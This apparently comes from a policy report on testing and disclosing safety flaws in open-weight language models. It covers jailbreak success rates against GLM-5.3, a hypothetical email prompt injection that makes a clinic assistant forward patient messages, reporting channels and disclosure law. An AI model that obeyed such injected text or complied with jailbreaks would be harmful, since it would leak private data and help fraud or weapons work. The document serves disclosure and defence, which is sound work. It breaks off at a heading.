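The most detailed public criticism of GLM-5.3's safeguards came from Anthropic, a competitor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic can use this result to argue that customers should choose Claude and that governments should worry about open weights.

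The comparison is fair in one respect, because it reflects what an attacker can get, either Z.ai's model to download or Claude behind Anthropic's filters. It doesn't show which company did better at training its model to refuse, since Claude also had those filters.

Anthropic also published figures that could hurt its sales. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. That makes a much cheaper rival look nearly as good, although it also strengthens the policy argument. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities.

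Reports on a rival's model can include accusations unrelated to any flaw. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal copy of sorts, trained on the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't comment, and the claim remains unproven.

Rivals also get free research, because they can try a published attack on their own models before criminals do. Open and closed models can share a weakness, as gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini did, so a company should check its own models for a competitor's flaw before advertising it.

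### What attackers learn and what deployers need

Publishing a jailbreak does little to help an attacker who runs the model at home, because they can download an abliterated copy. It is much more useful to an attacker who wants to misuse somebody else's chatbot or hijack a company's agent, because they can't change the weights and have to find a prompt that works.

A warning also helps deployers most in those cases, because a deployer cannot protect itself from a flaw it hasn't been told about. This argument for disclosure is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can protect customers without telling them about the flaw. Keeping a flaw private also protects deployers only until somebody else finds it.

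Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos objects that attackers react faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is right that a hospital may need months to test a new model. But if someone told the hospital to switch off an assistant that reads outside email, it could do so the same afternoon.

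A public warning can leave out the exact wording of an attack. Chang and colleagues published the general strategies and each one's success rate against each model, but not Cisco's collection of prompts. Deployers can learn from this to test long conversations, while attackers learn little that wasn't already widely known. For a specific flaw, a deployer would also need to know which versions and set-ups it affects, and which filter or setting reduces it. To confirm that its own filter works, the deployer needs the attack itself, which the developer or tester would have to share privately. A developer can do this with the large hosts, but it has no list of everyone else who downloaded the model.

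## How reputation affects the choice to test, patch and publish

A developer that pays for testing decides how much to buy and usually decides whether anyone else learns the results. Both decisions affect its reputation, and the choices that make the developer look best may leave people running a flawed model.

### Three ways to handle a known flaw

Suppose a developer knows of a flaw in a model it has released. Let q be the chance that somebody else independently finds and publishes the same flaw. The illustration below uses invented costs in arbitrary units.

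If the developer keeps quiet and leaves the flaw in place, it loses nothing unless somebody else publishes the flaw, in which case it loses 10 because it looks both careless and secretive. Its average loss is therefore 10q, where q is the probability that somebody else publishes. Making a patch costs 2. A developer that releases the patch without announcing it loses another 2 if the flaw becomes public anyway, so its average loss is 2 + 2q. If it publishes the flaw along with the patch, it loses 2 on the patch and 1 through embarrassment, for a total of 3 whatever the value of q.

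The developer loses the same amount from silence as from an unannounced patch when 10q = 2 + 2q, or q = 0.25. It loses the same amount from an unannounced patch as from publication when 2 + 2q = 3, or q = 0.5.

| q | Silence | Unannounced patch | Patch and publication | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | Silence |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Silence or an unannounced patch |
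| 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Unannounced patch |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Either kind of patch |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | Patch and publication |

A developer that cares only about these costs will therefore stay silent when q is below 0.25, patch without an announcement between 0.25 and 0.5, and publish above 0.5. These thresholds depend on the costs. If the patch cost 6 instead of 2, silence would be cheapest up to q = 0.7, and an unannounced patch would never be the cheapest option. This case matters for flaws that a developer can remove only by expensive retraining.

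Releasing the weights raises q, because anyone can test the model for as long as copies exist. If outsiders have a 5% chance each month of finding and publishing the flaw, the chance that they have done so is 14% after three months, 46% after a year and 71% after two years. With the costs above, a developer will keep quiet if it looks only three months ahead, to the launch of its next model, but will publish if it looks two years ahead. The short view is partly reasonable, since a flaw is less embarrassing when few people still use the model.

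### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Before this, the developer had to choose whether to look for flaws at all. Suppose a developer that never tested its model loses only 6 when an outsider publishes the flaw, because it can honestly say it didn't know. A developer that doesn't test then loses 6q on average.

A developer that has tested and found the flaw loses least by staying silent when q is below 0.25, and by patching without an announcement when q is between 0.25 and 0.5. Silence loses it 10q and the unannounced patch 2 + 2q, and in these ranges both are more than the 6q it would lose if it hadn't tested. At q = 0.5, patching and not testing both lose it 3. The developer therefore does better not to test whenever q is below 0.5, even if testing is free. This holds however likely the model is to have the flaw, because a developer whose model doesn't have it loses nothing either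 way.

Testing can also help the developer build a better model. IBM uses bounty reports to train later versions of Granite. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that evaluators often improve a model's skill at the tasks they are testing, and that the developer may learn from this how to make its models more capable in general.

Suppose each flaw the developer finds is worth v to it in this way, even if it does nothing about the released model. Before counting v, testing leaves the developer worse off than not testing by 4q when q is at most 0.25, and by 2 − 4q when q is between 0.25 and 0.5. The difference is greatest at q = 0.25, where it is 1. The developer does better by not testing only where the difference is larger than v.

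| Value of finding the flaw (v) | When ignorance is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0 | q below 0.5 |
| 0.5 | q between 0.125 and 0.375 |
| 1 or more | Never |

A testing fee, by contrast, makes testing less attractive. If the fee exceeds the value of the finding by 0.5, the developer does better not to test when q is below about 0.58.

In the middle row of the table, when q is below 0.125, the developer tests, uses what it learns in its next model and says nothing about the current one. The testing is worthwhile for the developer and its future customers, but people running the released copy get nothing from it.

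Much depends on the assumption that a developer loses more if it knew about the flaw (10 instead of 6). There are good reasons to think that knowing can increase the loss. An engineer's email about a danger may later help somebody sue the company, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies in safety-critical fields will tend to suppress such records unless required to keep them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines insurance for AI, describes this happening after computer break-ins, when companies and their insurers sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers and bury the investigators' findings so that they can't be used as evidence of negligence. This evidence comes from cyber insurance, and the paper argues by analogy that the same will happen in AI. The analogy is plausible because a confidential red-team report can serve as evidence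 in much the same way.

If nobody could ever prove that the developer knew, its loss from silence would be 6q instead of 10q. The developer would be more willing to test, because it could always keep quiet and be no worse off than if it hadn't tested. But it would also be less willing to disclose what it found, because silence would be its best option until q reached 0.5, a higher threshold than before.

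This trade-off also applies to ordinary products. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) find that consumers benefit when companies must disclose what they already know about risks, but that companies investigate risks more when they are allowed to keep bad results to themselves. They conclude that voluntary disclosure could therefore be better for society overall, though not in every case.

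That could happen with the invented costs. If a finding is worth 1, a developer that is allowed to keep quiet never does worse by testing. If the law forced it to patch and publish every flaw it found, testing would cost 3 − 1 = 2 and not testing would cost 6q, so it would have a reason to test only if q were above one-third.

A weak test can also give a developer most of the advantages of not knowing about a flaw. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that companies may design evaluations that aren't rigorous enough because failing one might harm their reputation. A weak test can miss the flaw and still give the developer a good score to advertise. If an outsider later publishes the flaw, the developer can say that it tested the model and found nothing.

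### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

None of these sums includes the harm to the flaw's victims. If criminals use the flaw to defraud a thousand strangers, the developer loses nothing extra unless somebody connects the fraud to the model. A criminal who finds the flaw and keeps it secret doesn't raise q, which counts only published discoveries.

Suppose the flaw will do 2 units of harm to strangers, and that either kind of patch would prevent it. If the developer had to pay for that harm, it would lose 2 + 10q by staying silent and 2 + 6q by not testing. With an unannounced patch it would lose 2 + 2q, which is less than either as long as there is any chance that an outsider will publish. A fairly small liability would therefore remove the advantage of silence and of not testing.

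Liability law can make the developer pay for the harm its model causes, but the effect on disclosure depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell find that such a company gains nothing by hiding what it knows, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, and their original trade-off between compulsory and voluntary disclosure remains.

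Even under strict liability, a patch would not fix copies of the model that other people have already downloaded. If an attacker causes harm with a private copy, the patch prevents little of it, so the prospect of paying damages gives the developer more reason to test before release. A court would also have to trace the harm to the model, which is difficult when the victim has only a fraudulent message as evidence.

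### When silence counts as bad news

Economists published two versions of a more hopeful argument in the same year. In both, customers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, which forces sellers to reveal bad news.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as they like but can't lie, because buyers will check afterwards. If a box held three apples, the seller would get a better price by promising at least three than by saying nothing. Buyers therefore assume that a box sold without a promise is empty, and that one promised to hold at least six holds exactly six. Being vague gains the seller nothing, so they may as well give the true number.

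In the other version, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of information about a product and can withhold any of them but not falsify them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so he does best to reveal everything.

Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only part of the information. The salesman then reports his most favourable items, and the buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst item he reported. A model card is similar, because few people will read every test result. If a developer has 40 comparable results and shows ten, readers should assume that none of the other 30 is better than the worst of the ten.

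The argument requires that buyers can check what the seller tells them, and open weights meet this condition unusually well. Grossman contrasts a diamond seller who states a stone's weight with a doctor who claims to be the best in the world. A developer that just calls its model safe makes a claim like the doctor's. But if it says that a particular attack succeeded in 23 of 1,000 attempts on a named version, and publishes the judge and settings, anyone with a copy of the model and the attack can repeat the test.

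The argument also works only if buyers know that the seller has information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom assumes that buyers can tell when the salesman is hiding something, and leaves the case where they can't for later work.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the managers have any information to withhold. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that buyers can't reasonably assume the worst about every silent seller, since some have nothing to report. A seller with bad enough news can then stay silent and look like one that has no news.

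Another invented example shows how many developers can hide this way. Suppose 100 developers make models whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Of these developers, 75 know their scores from private tests, and the other 25 haven't tested. Buyers can't tell which developers have tested, so they judge any silent developer by the average score of the silent group.

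The break-even score is about 33. The 50 tested developers above it publish, while the 25 below it stay silent, as do the 25 that never tested. The untested models average 50 and the tested models with unpublished scores average about 17, so the silent group as a whole averages about 33. A developer with a score of 40 therefore gains by publishing, and one with a score of 20 gains by staying silent. If 99 of the 100 developers had tested, only those with scores below about 9 would gain by hiding them.

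Whether a developer publishes therefore depends on how sure outsiders are that one that stays silent has results. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, similarly finds that a company discloses more when investors are more likely to learn whether it has received information.

Open weights help outsiders much less with this. Anyone can test the released model, which raises q, but inspecting it doesn't reveal whether the developer commissioned a private test or what the testers found. Contracts may also stop the testers from talking. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reported that many people who worked for AI companies or evaluated models for them had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection at the time. It also listed companies' fear that leaks could damage their reputations as a barrier to sharing results even with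 the government.

If a developer announced each test before it began, readers would know that results existed and could draw conclusions if none appeared. IBM did part of this by naming the two security firms that had tested Granite. On Milgrom's reasoning, readers should suspect that the unpublished findings were unflattering. But IBM may have had good results and other reasons not to publish them, such as not wanting to show attackers what to try. Stanford's transparency index gave IBM full marks without seeing the findings, so IBM had nothing to gain on that measure by publishing them.

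*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes that outside evaluators assess leading AI companies from the inside, considers several levels of publication. If the evaluators publish nothing, more developers may agree to host them, but there will be no public pressure to fix what they find. If only the fact of the assessment is announced, it isn't secret, but the public wouldn't learn what the evaluators found or whether the developer dealt with it. A standard rating would reveal more, and could help readers compare developers if the assessments were similar enough.

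A developer's reply to bad news sometimes reveals what the developer had withheld. In Jung and Kwon (1988), *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, outsiders independently learn bad news about a company, and the managers then release information showing that the truth is less bad than people feared. Suppose a security firm reports that an attack works 60% of the time, and the developer responds with its own test from last spring, in which the attack worked 30% of the time. The reply may calm customers, but it also shows that the developer had known about the attack for months.

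A law that requires developers to publish every test result can discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, conclude that a seller will avoid testing only if disclosure is compulsory. If developers obey the law, one that publishes nothing cannot have tested its model, so customers have no reason to suspect it of hiding a bad score. Without the law, customers do suspect a developer that publishes nothing, and one that can easily test may have to test and publish to remove the suspicion.

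Together with Polinsky and Shavell's result, this is a strong reason not to require publication while leaving testing optional. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues for broader duties to document risks, backed by outside scrutiny, so that the public and the courts can judge how well a developer manages them. If those duties included testing, a developer could no longer stay ignorant of the risks by choosing not to test, but someone would still have to judge whether its tests were hard enough.

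### What bad publicity has done to companies

These models only show what a developer would do if publicity hurt it by a given amount. The size of that harm has to be estimated from evidence, most of which comes from other kinds of product.

For ordinary software, Telang and Wattal (2007) measured how the announcement of a vulnerability affects a company's share price in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They compared the movement of software companies' shares around the announcement with the movement expected from the market as a whole. On average, a company's shares lost about 0.6% of their value, and they lost more if the company had no patch ready when the news came out.

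The finding about patches fits the invented costs above, in which a developer loses more when an outsider exposes an unpatched flaw. But the companies in the study sold software they could repair on customers' machines, and many customers depended on those repairs. Investors may react differently to a model that people download for free. The same percentage of Z.ai's mid-July market value would be about $390 million, several times the previous year's revenue, but nobody has shown that its investors respond to jailbreaks in this way.

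An older example from AI is Gender Shades, a public audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that identify a person's gender from a photograph. It found that the products made more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin, and it published each company's results by name. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) then retested the three companies' products on the same set of photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

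All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The new versions cut error rates by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's product still got 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong, with an overall error rate of 8.7%. Kairos's got 22.5% of them wrong, with an overall error rate of 6.6%.

This is encouraging evidence that naming companies can lead to repairs, but it is limited because there were only five companies and the named ones weren't chosen at random. The first audit hadn't tested Amazon or Kairos, so the figures don't show whether their products had improved over the same period. The named companies might also have been working on new versions already. They knew which photographs the auditors had used, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other faces.

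The three companies also had a simpler job than the developer of an open-weight model. They ran their products on their own servers, so one new version could reach every customer, and the fix improved what customers were paying for. A developer that stops its model from writing fraudulent messages mostly helps people who aren't its customers, and the change may annoy some of its customers. Four years later, *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) reported that researchers were still struggling to understand what such audits achieve in the real world.

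Recent cases involving open-weight models provide only weak evidence about reputation. Chinese models' estimated share of business use on OpenRouter was growing rapidly when Cisco published poor results for DeepSeek and Qwen. Such reports clearly didn't stop the growth, but the models were also becoming more capable and might have spread faster without the bad publicity.

Individual developers' responses are also hard to interpret. Moonshot did not publicly respond to Mindgard. Mistral got poor results from Cisco and the Future of Life Institute, but those results don't show whether it lost customers or changed how it tests. Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 after GLM-5.2 was criticized, but there is no evidence that the criticism was the reason.

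A better study would track weekly requests to a model before and after a damaging report, and compare them with requests to similar models that the report didn't name. It would also need to separate customers by type, because a report that a model rarely refuses could put off a bank that wants a polite chatbot but attract a security team like Hugging Face's.

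## When and to whom to disclose a flaw in released weights

Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model has to decide whom to tell, how much detail to give and how long to wait before making it public. Software researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. This practice depends on assumptions that are only partly true of model weights.

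### Why researchers wait

The argument for waiting runs as follows:

1. The vendor can make a fix during the waiting period.
2. Users will install the fix once it comes out.
3. Attackers don't yet know about the flaw, and few will find it during the wait.
4. Publishing early would therefore cause attacks that a short delay would prevent.

The timetable in Project Zero's *90+30 policy* follows this argument closely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch, then waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users have time to install it. If the vendor releases the patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If the vendor misses the 90-day deadline, Project Zero publishes anyway.

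The deadline exists partly because attackers may already know about the flaw. Google (2015) argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding software flaws than defenders do. When Google finds a flaw in a prominent product, advanced attackers often know about it already, and a long wait leaves users exposed.

### Two flaws in the same model

Suppose testers find two flaws in one released model. One is a prompt injection, in which text hidden in an email makes a clinic's assistant, which runs on the model, forward patients' messages to a stranger. The other is a jailbreak that gets the model to write fraudulent bank messages.

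Retraining the model may take the developer months, but the clinic's software supplier needs only hours to stop the assistant from sending email, and a host can add a filter within days. Telling only the vendor makes sense for ordinary software because usually nobody else can write the patch. But hosts and deployers can act on the injection sooner than the developer can, so they gain very little from a waiting period in which only the developer knows about it. Hosts can also filter for the jailbreak, but their filters don't cover a copy of the model running on a fraudster's laptop.

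Many people won't act on a warning. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models with known security problems and found 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 code repositories, although security advisories were available. Those problems come from unsafe files and careless loading, not from what the models write, but a patched model would also help only if the same sort of people paid attention. A deployer who acts on a warning about the injection protects its own patients, whatever other deployers do. But a fix for the jailbreak won't protect the fraudster's victims, however many honest users install it.

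It is also less safe to assume that attackers don't yet know about a flaw in open weights. Someone attacking a closed model leaves traces in the developer's logs, and the developer may notice them and shorten the wait before disclosure. An attacker with a downloaded copy can try thousands of injections in private, and the developer may learn that one worked only when a victim complains. Keeping the jailbreak secret mainly protects hosted services and any closed models with the same weakness.

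Delaying public disclosure of the injection gives hosts and deployers time to protect themselves, provided somebody tells them about it. The delay should end once they have a working filter or setting, even if the developer hasn't released new weights. A few weeks would often be enough.

Delaying disclosure of a jailbreak gives hosts time to add a filter and other developers time to check their own models. After that, waiting longer achieves nothing, because the copies on private machines will be just as easy to jailbreak in a year. The more important decision is how much to publish. Someone who discovers how to get a model's help with a pathogen could reasonably keep the working prompts private for good, since they will stay dangerous.

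### Whether publication speeds up repairs

A deadline may also make vendors work faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports between researchers and vendors. They estimated that when a flaw became public, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch became nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of finishing each day, raising that to 2.5% would cut the average time to a patch from 100 days to 40.

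People don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so it is hard to separate the effect of publicity from the seriousness of the flaw. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalysed the team's shared data, plotted the raw figures for 2001 to 2003 and found that vendors took longer to patch public flaws, the opposite of the original finding. The blogger suggested that people keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, he concluded that private flaws took about 35% longer to patch, which would support the original finding. But he seems to have read his result backwards, since a positive figure in that kind of model normally means faster patching. He also called the model's quality very poor. His post is a reason for caution about the size of the effect, but it doesn't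 refute a more careful study.

Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, but *Is open source security a myth* compared 17 widely used packages and found no significant difference in how the two groups patched. There is therefore little reason to expect a developer to fix flaws faster just because it publishes its weights.

As evidence for deadlines, Project Zero (2019) reported that one vendor's response had become 40% faster, but that is a single company, chosen by a team defending its own policy. A deadline can also be too short. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) examined waiting periods of 45 to 182 days and found indirect evidence that 45 or 60 days may not be practical. AI tools may have changed that. According to OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), coordinated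 disclosure still works, but attacks, reports and fixes now come faster.

Publicly disclosing a flaw doesn't guarantee a quick fix. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. In another study, of Python packages, developers fixed about 41% of 1,396 reported vulnerabilities only after they became public, with a median delay of two months.

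More recent figures are hard to interpret because the records are poor. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that, for critical vulnerabilities, the average time between reserving a catalogue number and publishing the entry had fallen to about 33 days by 2024, but the median time to remediation was 1,668 days, or more than four and a half years. That delay may partly reflect missing or late entries. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined 3,756 vulnerabilities that attackers had reportedly exploited and found a dated patch for only 590. None of the records showed when anyone had told the vendor, so vendthe response times could not be calculated.

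This research concerns companies that could send a patch to their customers. Publicity might similarly push the developer of an open-weight model to retrain it or release a better guard model, but it can't make people install either one. A developer facing an expensive retraining run might also edit the model card instead.

### Where testers can report flaws now

Reporting is difficult even for people who know the industry well. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published in AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The table omits Anthropic because it covers only developers that have released open weights, and Anthropic's models are closed.

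| Developer and models | Where to report bad model behaviour | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | A form for harmful content; private bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, though the documented ones cover closed products | Bounty hunters must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google (Gemma) | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No promise of action; its security programme excludes jailbreaks |
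| Meta (Llama) | No documented route for jailbreaks | Its security programme excludes them |
| SpaceXAI (older Grok models) | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| IBM (Granite) | A HackerOne bounty | By invitation; the attack must get past Granite Guardian |

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons inside its products. But someone running Gemma on their own computer doesn't have these buttons. The buttons also collect complaints about single replies, with no space to explain a jailbreak method.

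Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's address in October 2025, when the company was called xAI, to report a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. He sent redacted screenshots showing that the model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic response. Mindgard also heard nothing from Moonshot about Kimi 2.6, so American companies aren't the only ones that fail to reply.

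Anthropic's newer scheme for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking is much better, although it covers only a closed model and pays nothing. Anyone can send a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can tell other affected companies, and they can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The developer of an open-weight model could adopt these terms unchanged.

Reporting forms also cause problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had 53. Most systems collected only the model's name or left other details to a free-text box. For an open-weight model, the developer would also need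 to know the exact version, its numerical precision, who was hosting it and whether a guard model was running.

### The tester's legal position

Attacking a closed model usually breaks its terms of use. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because they are part of security programmes that often exclude jailbreaks.

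A tester who has downloaded the weights is probably safer than one who uses the developer's hosted model. Hacking laws mostly forbid entering other people's systems without permission, and this tester is using their own computer and has no account for the developer to close. The model's licence may still restrict what they can do with it, and if they repeat the attack on a hosted copy, they also have to consider the host's terms.

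Downloading the weights does not protect a tester when the output itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues point out that possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even if it is synthetic and the tester keeps it only as evidence. Sending it to the developer may also be a crime. Few of the reporting systems they compared gave any guidance on this. Their own system includes a question about such material at the start, does not accept it and directs the person to the proper authorities.

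### Getting the report to everyone who can act

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes in two stages. Developers would first open year-round reporting channels for many kinds of harm. They would also publish a rubric for judging severity, detailed enough for a biologist or security specialist to tell whether a report qualifies. Ideally, a tester could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include these cases in published statistics.

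Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would receive reports, grade them against a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make repairs before the tester could publish and take credit. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people jailbreak each model and how long repairs take.

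This would be a large improvement for closed models, but the proposal assumes that a company can usually fix a jailbreak after learning of it. An open-weight developer could score well on repair time by uploading a new checkpoint within ten days, even if hardly anyone installed it. The clearinghouse would therefore need to notify hosts, who aren't on the proposed list, and track how many of them had updated. Its severity rubric should also distinguish attacks that require the jailbreak from those anyone could carry out by removing the safeguards from a private copy.

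One way to reach them is to label each report with the models it affects and let people subscribe to the labels. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to "Llama 3.3" and government agencies to flaws that affect cybersecurity. The idea comes from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how outsiders should disclose AI flaws. That paper also calls for standard report forms, agreed rules for testers and safe harbours that cover flaws in general-purpose AI. A host could then subscribe to every model it offers, and a law firm with its own version of Llama could subscribe to the model it started from.

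The firm may not know which model that was. A more serious problem is that anyone can make a derivative in an afternoon, including an attacker who wants early access to reports. The system could send the full report only to hosts whose identity it has checked, and send everyone else a notice of the affected versions and what to switch off.

Longpre and colleagues have built part of this system, a tool called FLARE-AI. It has six required questions and produces a machine-readable report. When the tester tags a model, the tool suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases to send the report to, and the tester chooses among them. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers.

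*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI in July, when it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. CERT/CC is one of its partners. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, specialists there will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also give a flaw a CVE number.

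FLARE-AI draws on consultations with 49 experts, including staff from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but none from the Chinese companies that make most of the strongest open-weight models. It leaves for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning. Hugging Face's involvement is promising because the company could put a warning on the model's download page.

### Full detail, a summary or private notice

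A tester who publishes everything, including the prompts, lets anybody check the claim and lets deployers test their own filters, but also gives attackers a working method. For a jailbreak, the tester can reply that attackers already have abliterated copies. Publication would still expose a shop's chatbot or a closed model with the same weakness. The argument about abliterated copies doesn't apply to the email injection, because the attacker needs the method to reach the clinic.

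Publishing only a summary gives attackers less information, but readers have to trust the tester. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, reduces this problem by keeping two sets of evidence. The public set has cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and overall results. Affected companies and peer reviewers can see the full transcripts in confidence. The researchers can also give them a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files that would no longer match if anyone altered the files. Reviewers can use the code to confirm that they all received the same evidence.

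A summary may still give a skilled attacker enough to reproduce the attack. Research by one of the two AI Frontiers authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Someone who learns which combination worked has much less searching to do. A tester could leave out the combination and still tell deployers how to protect themselves.

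Notifying the developer privately keeps the method from attackers for longest, but the developer can ignore the notice and leave deployers uninformed. Researchers therefore usually set a deadline after which they will publish the flaw. Once notified, the developer can no longer claim that it didn't know about the flaw. Sending a copy of the notice to a coordinator such as CERT/CC creates an independent record of the date.

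Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI privately reports flaws it finds in other people's software and sets no fixed deadline. It may publish without the vendor's permission if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or doesn't respond, or if the vendor seems unlikely to act. By those standards, Mindgard was entitled to publish after Moonshot failed to reply. OpenAI gives testers in its own private bounties less freedom than it keeps for itself, since they need its consent to publish.

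For the email injection, the red team should probably notify the developer and the main hosts privately, then within weeks publish a summary that includes ways for deployers to protect themselves. It can publish the full method once hosts have working filters. For the fraud jailbreak, a summary would be enough for nearly everyone, and the red team could share the prompts in confidence with developers that want to test their own models.

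### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, even if they have published the weights. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so nobody has to report it as an incident when a tester finds a flaw, for example by getting a model to describe a weapon.

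The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets a deadline of two to fifteen days for a first report, depending on the kind of harm. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code recognizes that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks. Telling downstream users comes closest to a duty to warn deployers about a known flaw, but only companies that sign the code commit to following it, as Mistral has reportedly done.

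The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, sets tighter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. A company that sells a program or device containing a model would generally have to comply.

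It is less clear whether the Act covers weights by themselves. The Act applies to hardware and software, and defines software as computer code. A file of weights contains numbers that a separate program uses, so a developer could argue that it isn't code. A regulator could answer that the weights are a component of the software, since the program is useless without them. The Act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a developer that gives its weights away to attract customers to its cloud service might not qualify.

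Even on the broadest reading, the duty begins only when the developer learns that somebody is exploiting the flaw. A developer that can't see how people use its downloaded model will rarely discover this on its own, and neither law requires a tester to tell it.

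## Whether a tester paid by the developer can be independent

Anyone reading a commissioned report needs to know whether the tester was free to contradict the developer. People usually look first at who paid, but a developer can shape a test in other ways too. Five questions cover most of them:

- Who chooses the tester?
- Who sets the scope?
- Who pays?
- Who approves publication?
- Who decides which problems to fix?

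A tester can be independent of the developer in one respect but not in another in the same engagement. The public could well learn more from a contractor who takes a large fee but is free to publish everything than from a university team that works unpaid but needs the developer's permission to publish.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

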